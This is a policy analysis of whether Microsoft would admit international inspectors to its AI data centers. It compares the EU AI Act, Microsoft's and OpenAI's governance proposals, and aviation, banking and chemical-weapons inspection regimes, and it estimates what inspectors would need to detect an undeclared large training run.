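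The Commission can order a developer to reduce a serious risk and can restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. These powers are closer to the Blueprint's model license than anything in DORA. However, developers do not need the Commission's approval before they release a model, and the AI Act's article on evaluations provides for access to the model but does not mention entering a data center.

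The Commission also depends on developers to tell it about their largest models. The AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition or learning that it will. The cloud operator has no such duty to report the run, so the Commission lacks the cross-check that Microsoft suggested in 2023. If a developer hid a large training run in a Dublin data center, the Commission might never learn of the model, though it has the mandate to evaluate it. The financial supervisors could enter the building, but they would have no mandate to look for the run.

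## Would Microsoft's position extend to international inspectors?

Microsoft does not appear to have said publicly whether it would admit international inspectors to its AI data centers. These inspectors would work for a body created by treaty and check whether the host country was keeping an agreement, whereas European financial supervisors enter data centers under the EU's own law. Microsoft has made several proposals for international AI rules, but they mostly leave the supervision of companies to national governments.

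### What Microsoft and OpenAI proposed in 2023

International cooperation was one of Microsoft's three goals for model licensing in the Blueprint. The company thought that "domestic initiatives alone will not be sufficient" to prevent misuse, and wanted licensing to help countries "with shared safety and security goals" work together. That wording suggests allies more than rivals such as China, but an inspection treaty would most need to cover developers in rival countries.

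A month later, in *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally*, Smith proposed a voluntary code for the G7 countries, the rest of the European Union, India and Indonesia. Its key elements would be safety brakes, licenses for highly capable models and duties for AI infrastructure, which countries that signed would add to their national rules. Developers would attest that their systems met international standards. A system certified as safe in one country would qualify as safe in the others, just as an airplane does not need refitting on its way from Brussels to New York.

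Smith went a little further on high-risk systems, such as AI that runs power grids. He wrote that these "could require additional international regulatory agencies", perhaps modeled on the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards. This is probably the closest he has come to proposing an international regulator. But he raised the idea cautiously, in a single sentence, and ICAO does not inspect companies.

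Three days before Microsoft published the Blueprint, OpenAI had asked for much more. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman and two other founders wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The authority would cover any project above a threshold of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how they released their models. The founders thought tracking computing and energy use could help make this workable. They suggested that companies start voluntarily and that individual countries follow.

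The founders wanted this only for "superintelligence", meaning future systems far more capable than people, and they opposed such burdens for less powerful models. They did not say whether "inspect systems" meant entering buildings. But Azure was OpenAI's only cloud at the time, so an authority that tracked OpenAI's computing would have needed Microsoft's cooperation. The Blueprint mentions "important forthcoming contributions" from OpenAI, so Microsoft knew its partner was working on the subject. But it did not endorse an international inspectorate there or in Smith's proposals a month later.

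UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported OpenAI's idea, but the Carnegie Endowment (2024) observed that the search for a single global institution had faded by March 2024.

### Microsoft's plan of 2024

In October 2023, Microsoft invited experts on aviation, nuclear, financial and scientific bodies to a workshop at its headquarters. The following May, it published their studies along with its own plan in *Global Governance* (Microsoft, 2024). An updated edition followed in September, after outside experts had asked for more attention to science, according to *Global governance* (Smith and Crampton, 2024).

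Under the plan, a network of AI safety institutes, such as Britain's, would develop common standards. Each government would license its own compute providers, the companies that supply computing power for AI. To get a license, a provider would have to meet global security standards and check its customers. A developer would have to notify its home government before training a highly capable model, and prove to its provider that it had done so. The provider would separately report very large uses of computing to its own government. Governments would then exchange these notices and reports and compare them.

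This restores the cross-check that Smith had left out of his Senate testimony and extends it across borders. If a French company trained a model in a Microsoft data center in Iowa, for example, France would receive the developer's notice and the United States would receive Microsoft's report. If the American report had no matching French notice, officials would know something was wrong.

Microsoft also explained why it wanted home governments in charge of the companies that develop and offer these models. It wrote that this would probably answer many countries' concerns about "excessive regulatory inspection risking leakage of sensitive information", though it did not say that it shared those concerns. A home government could still inspect the companies it licensed, but no foreign official would need to enter a data center. Microsoft chose this plan knowing that international inspection was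 an alternative, since the same book describes the IAEA's inspections, video monitoring and sample analysis.

### Who checks whom in aviation, banking and chemicals

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits governments, not airlines, airports or other companies, as its *Frequently Asked Questions* explains. It began regular, mandatory safety audits of its member states in January 1999 because of widespread concern about how well those states supervised aviation, according to ICAO's *USOAP Background and Evolution*. Auditors examine a country's laws, resources and ability to apply ICAO's standards. The public can see summaries of the safety results, but only member states can see the security results. By January 2025, ICAO had carried out audits or related work in 187 of its 193 member states.

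ICAO audits carry no penalty, but the United States or the European Union may restrict the airlines of a country with poor results. If an AI agency worked the same way, its auditors might ask whether the American regulator had enough qualified staff to supervise Microsoft, but they would have no reason to visit the company's data centers in Iowa.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a group of governments that sets standards against money laundering, also checks countries. Officials from several members review another member's system and visit the country to judge how well the system works. The country has to prove that its system is effective, according to FATF's *More about mutual evaluations*. Reviewers usually talk to banks during the visit, but they grade the country. FATF isn't based on a treaty, but when it lists a country as failing, foreign banks impose higher costs and delays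 on customers from that country. Microsoft called this system of peer review "nimble and effective".

Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention do enter private plants. The convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons, but many industrial chemicals have both peaceful and military uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in some inks but can also be turned into mustard gas. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) therefore checks that companies use such chemicals for peaceful purposes.

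Companies first declare their chemicals to their own government, which reports to the OPCW. Britain, for instance, sends figures for the past year within 90 days of its end, and forecasts for the next year at least 60 or 90 days before it begins, depending on the chemical, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. OPCW inspectors then make routine visits to check the declarations. As of 2015, they carried out 241 industry inspections a year, and more than 80 countries had plants they could inspect, Diplomat Magazine reported.

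For a plant that makes thiodiglycol, the OPCW normally gives at least 48 hours' notice and stays for up to four days. The government escorts the inspectors, who compare the plant with the declaration, look at records and can ask for samples. Each country can refuse individual inspectors in advance. To protect trade secrets, inspectors may ask only for the information they need, and the OPCW restricts who can read it.

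A member state can also demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member state. The host cannot refuse, but it may protect secrets by covering equipment or logging off computers. In a data center, logging off the computers could hide what the inspectors came to check. The OPCW (2025) reminded its members that its staff must wait for a request before they can investigate an alleged use of chemical weapons.

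Chemical companies helped make these inspections workable. From the late 1980s, while governments were still negotiating, companies opened plants for trial inspections. The trials showed which records inspectors needed and which secrets they might see by accident. The main American trade association later urged the Senate to approve the treaty. It had a commercial reason to do so, because the convention restricts trade in listed chemicals with countries that stay out. The nuclear energy industry, by contrast, had a limited role in the IAEA until recently, according to the nuclear expert Trevor Findlay, whose view appears in Microsoft's blog post *Global governance* (2024).

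Microsoft's proposals resemble the aviation and banking systems, in which outsiders check governments and governments check companies. An inspection treaty for data centers would have to work more like the chemical weapons treaty.

### Checking a site with 100,000 chips

Suppose countries agree to announce every training run above 10^26 operations, and Microsoft declares that a site with 100,000 chips has not done one. If each chip performs 4×10^14 useful operations a second, as in the earlier examples, the site performs 4×10^19 a second. It could reach 10^26 in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

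Inspectors who came every three months might therefore find the chips serving customers and miss a training run that had ended weeks earlier. FATF's reviews would be far too infrequent. Its new round takes six years, according to its *Handout 5th Round Methodology*, and the site could complete about 75 such runs in that time.

The inspectors would have to account for what the chips had done since the last visit. Over 90 days, the site has 9 million chip-days available, where a chip-day is one chip working for one day. A secret run would take about 2.9 million of them. If Microsoft could prove that more than 6.1 million chip-days, or 68 percent, went to other work, too few would be left for the run.

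That calculation assumes the inspectors know how fast the chips worked. If, to be safe, they assumed the chips ran at their theoretical maximum of 10^15 operations a second, the run would need only 1.2 million chip-days, and Microsoft would have to account for 87 percent of the chips' time. The inspectors would also have to carry unexplained time over to the next visit and add it to that from other sites. Otherwise a developer could pause a run and finish it later or elsewhere.

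The share of chip-days Microsoft would have to account for also depends heavily on the agreed threshold. At the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, a run would take less than three days at the original speed, so Microsoft would have to account for about 97 percent of the chip-days.

Inspectors would first need to know how many chips the site has. They could check the serial numbers of a random sample of the declared chips. If 1,000 of the 100,000 chips were missing or had been swapped for another model, a sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. A sample would not reveal extra chips in an undeclared room, so the inspectors would also need floor plans and electricity records. At an assumed 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the site should draw about 140 megawatts. If it drew 200 megawatts, Microsoft would have to explain the difference.

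Electricity records are less useful for working out what the chips are doing, because training and serving customers both use a lot of power. Customer demand usually rises and falls over the day, while a training run can keep chips busy around the clock for weeks. But an operator could mix the two kinds of work or run extra tasks to disguise the pattern.

The most direct evidence would be the site's scheduling logs, which record the job each chip was working on. But Microsoft's own software writes these logs, so the inspectors would need something to compare them with. Sealed devices could measure how much data passes between servers without recording its content. In an ordinary large training run, thousands of chips continually exchange results, while much smaller groups of chips can usually serve customers with little traffic between the groups.

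Microsoft could make the check easier by limiting how many chips can exchange data quickly. If the limit were 1,000, a single group of chips would need almost eight years to reach 10^26 operations. Inspectors could then concentrate on the cables and switches. But Microsoft could no longer rent the whole site to one developer for a large training run. The limit also might not work for long, because researchers are finding ways to train models with less communication between chips.

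Inspectors could also rerun some of the computation. Yonadav Shavit, in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of a model's weights. The developer would keep records of how it trained the model, and inspectors would repeat parts of the training to check those records. They could similarly rerun the model's answers to customers, although small numerical differences between chips complicate the comparison.

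The rerunning would need secure equipment that both sides trust, placed inside the data center and reporting only whether the results match. Without it, an inspector might leave with a copy of the model. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about 2 terabytes, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox.

| Evidence | What it could show | What Microsoft might have to reveal |
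|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | How much computing the site can do | The size and equipment of the site |
| Electricity records | Signs of undeclared chips | How busy the site is |
| Scheduling logs | Which jobs used the chips, and for how long | Customers and their projects |
| Network measurements | Whether thousands of chips worked together | How developers organize training |
| Rerun samples | Whether the records are true | Model weights and customer data, unless secure equipment protects them |

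A site could pass the inventory check and still be hiding a run, so inspectors would need several kinds of evidence. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) identified six largely independent approaches to verification, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programs. They concluded that countries could eventually use such methods to verify rules on large-scale AI, but that many of the technologies had yet to be built or thoroughly tested. A treaty signed today would therefore have to rely heavily on records and staff interviews, at least at first.

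### From a national license to an international inspection

Someone who expects Microsoft to accept international inspectors might argue as follows:

1. Microsoft asked governments to license its AI data centers.
2. A government that licenses a data center will want to inspect it.
3. Microsoft was therefore prepared to accept inspections by its own government.
4. International inspectors would check much the same things.
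5. Microsoft would therefore accept them too.

Microsoft proposed licensing AI data centers in 2023 and again in its 2024 book. A government that licensed them would very likely want to inspect them. Microsoft never offered inspections, so it is less certain that it was prepared to accept them, but a company that asks for a license should expect to be inspected. The weakest step in extending Microsoft's position to international inspectors is the claim that they would do much the same job as a government's own.

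International inspectors would differ from American officials in nationality and in whom they answer to. The United States could prosecute an American official who leaked Microsoft's secrets, but it might have little recourse against a foreign inspector who had gone home. A treaty could let countries reject particular inspectors, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. The United States and China would probably reject each other's engineers. The international body would then need experts from other countries, and few people understand frontier training well enough to spot a disguised run.

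International inspectors would probably also see more than a licensing official would. Microsoft's proposed license mainly covered security, customer checks and safety brakes, and an official could be satisfied with a sample of customer files. To show inspectors that no large training run took place, Microsoft would have to account for most of the work at the site, including work for customers who had nothing to do with frontier AI.

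Many of those customers have contracts that promise confidentiality. Microsoft could change the contracts to allow inspections, much as its contracts with banks already allow audits. A hospital would probably not object to a device that counted data without reading it, but it might refuse to let foreign officials see patient records. Some customers, such as a European company that worries about American officials reading its data, might prefer inspectors who answer to many governments.

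Classified work is harder to accommodate. Microsoft runs separate cloud facilities for secret US government work, and the US government would almost certainly exclude them from inspection. It has a similar arrangement with the IAEA, offering civil nuclear facilities for inspection but excluding those of direct national security significance. But an excluded building with 100,000 AI chips would be an obvious place for a secret training run. Countries might agree to let inspectors estimate the building's capacity from its electricity supply, or to track chip sales, but neither would show what the chips were doing.

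Microsoft's strongest reason to prefer international inspection is that its rivals would face it too. A US license would not bind a Chinese company's data center in China, but a treaty could. This benefit depends on inspectors having equal access in both countries. If they could read logs in Iowa but only tour the building in Inner Mongolia, Microsoft would give up more information than its Chinese competitors, and the United States would learn little about Chinese data centers.

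### Washington's consent

Microsoft could already invite foreign experts to a data center, if export controls and its contracts allowed it. But the US government would have to join an international agreement before inspections could take place under one. A formal treaty would need the approval of two-thirds of the senators voting, and Congress would probably have to pass a law to carry it out.

Once that law was in force, Microsoft's consent would matter much less. If the owner of an American chemical plant turns away OPCW inspectors, the government can seek a search warrant. But the president can block an inspection that might threaten national security, and a similar law for AI would leave the final decision with the president. Microsoft's position therefore matters most before a treaty exists, when the company can support one, lobby against it or help design it.

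Julia Morse, a political scientist who wrote a chapter of Microsoft's 2024 book, argued that strong international bodies have depended on support from powerful countries such as the United States. Countries accepted the IAEA's intrusive checks partly because inspection gave them access to nuclear technology. American and Soviet interests also happened to align on the issue. The United States could offer other countries a similar bargain, with advanced chips in return for inspections, and its program for approved foreign data centers was already a step toward this. But it would gain no chips by opening its own sites, so it would need a different reward, most likely information from inside Chinese data centers.

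Talks at the United Nations have not come close to such a bargain. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments exchange experience and discuss cooperation on non-military AI. It has no power to inspect anyone. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026), published in January, was still proposing priorities and a process for the talks. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI.

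### Would Microsoft agree?

The best case that Microsoft's position would extend to international inspectors rests on its own reasoning. Microsoft argued that national rules would not be enough and that anyone with access to a model's weights can easily move them abroad. If that is right, strict licensing in the United States achieves little unless other countries enforce similar rules, and somebody has to check that they do. Microsoft also wanted governments to share information about training runs and recognize one another's approvals. A government would take a large risk by accepting a foreign approval without checking it, especially one from a rival.

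Microsoft already operates under a European law that lets supervisors enter its buildings, and it has agreed to audit rights for banks. Its foreign customers want assurance that they can depend on an American supplier, and an international certificate might help provide it. Chemical companies also had valuable secrets, but they decided that a treaty they had helped design was better than being excluded from trade. Microsoft might decide the same if, for example, countries made inspection a condition for selling AI services.

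The main reason to think Microsoft would not agree to international inspectors is that in 2024, after studying the nuclear inspectorate and the aviation and financial bodies, it proposed that home governments supervise companies. It said countries would prefer this partly because excessive inspection risked leaks. The license it wanted would also have brought commercial advantages that an inspection treaty might not. Inspection by foreign officials would expose Microsoft's secrets and those of OpenAI, a customer it partly owns.

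Microsoft's support for the license has also weakened since 2024, so inferring its present view of international inspectors from the 2023 proposal means assuming that it still wants the license.

The second case is stronger where inspectors would enter data centers. Microsoft's statements do support weaker international oversight, in which governments share reports and outsiders review how well each government supervises its companies. The company might later accept more, particularly if Chinese operators had to accept the same, but it has not committed to that.

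Microsoft could show its willingness to admit international inspectors without waiting for a treaty. It could set aside one hall of a data center, keep customers out of it, and invite experts from several countries to find out whether a large training job had run there. Only some of the tests could include a hidden run. Microsoft and governments would learn whether inspectors can tell when a job has run, and how much they need to see to do so.
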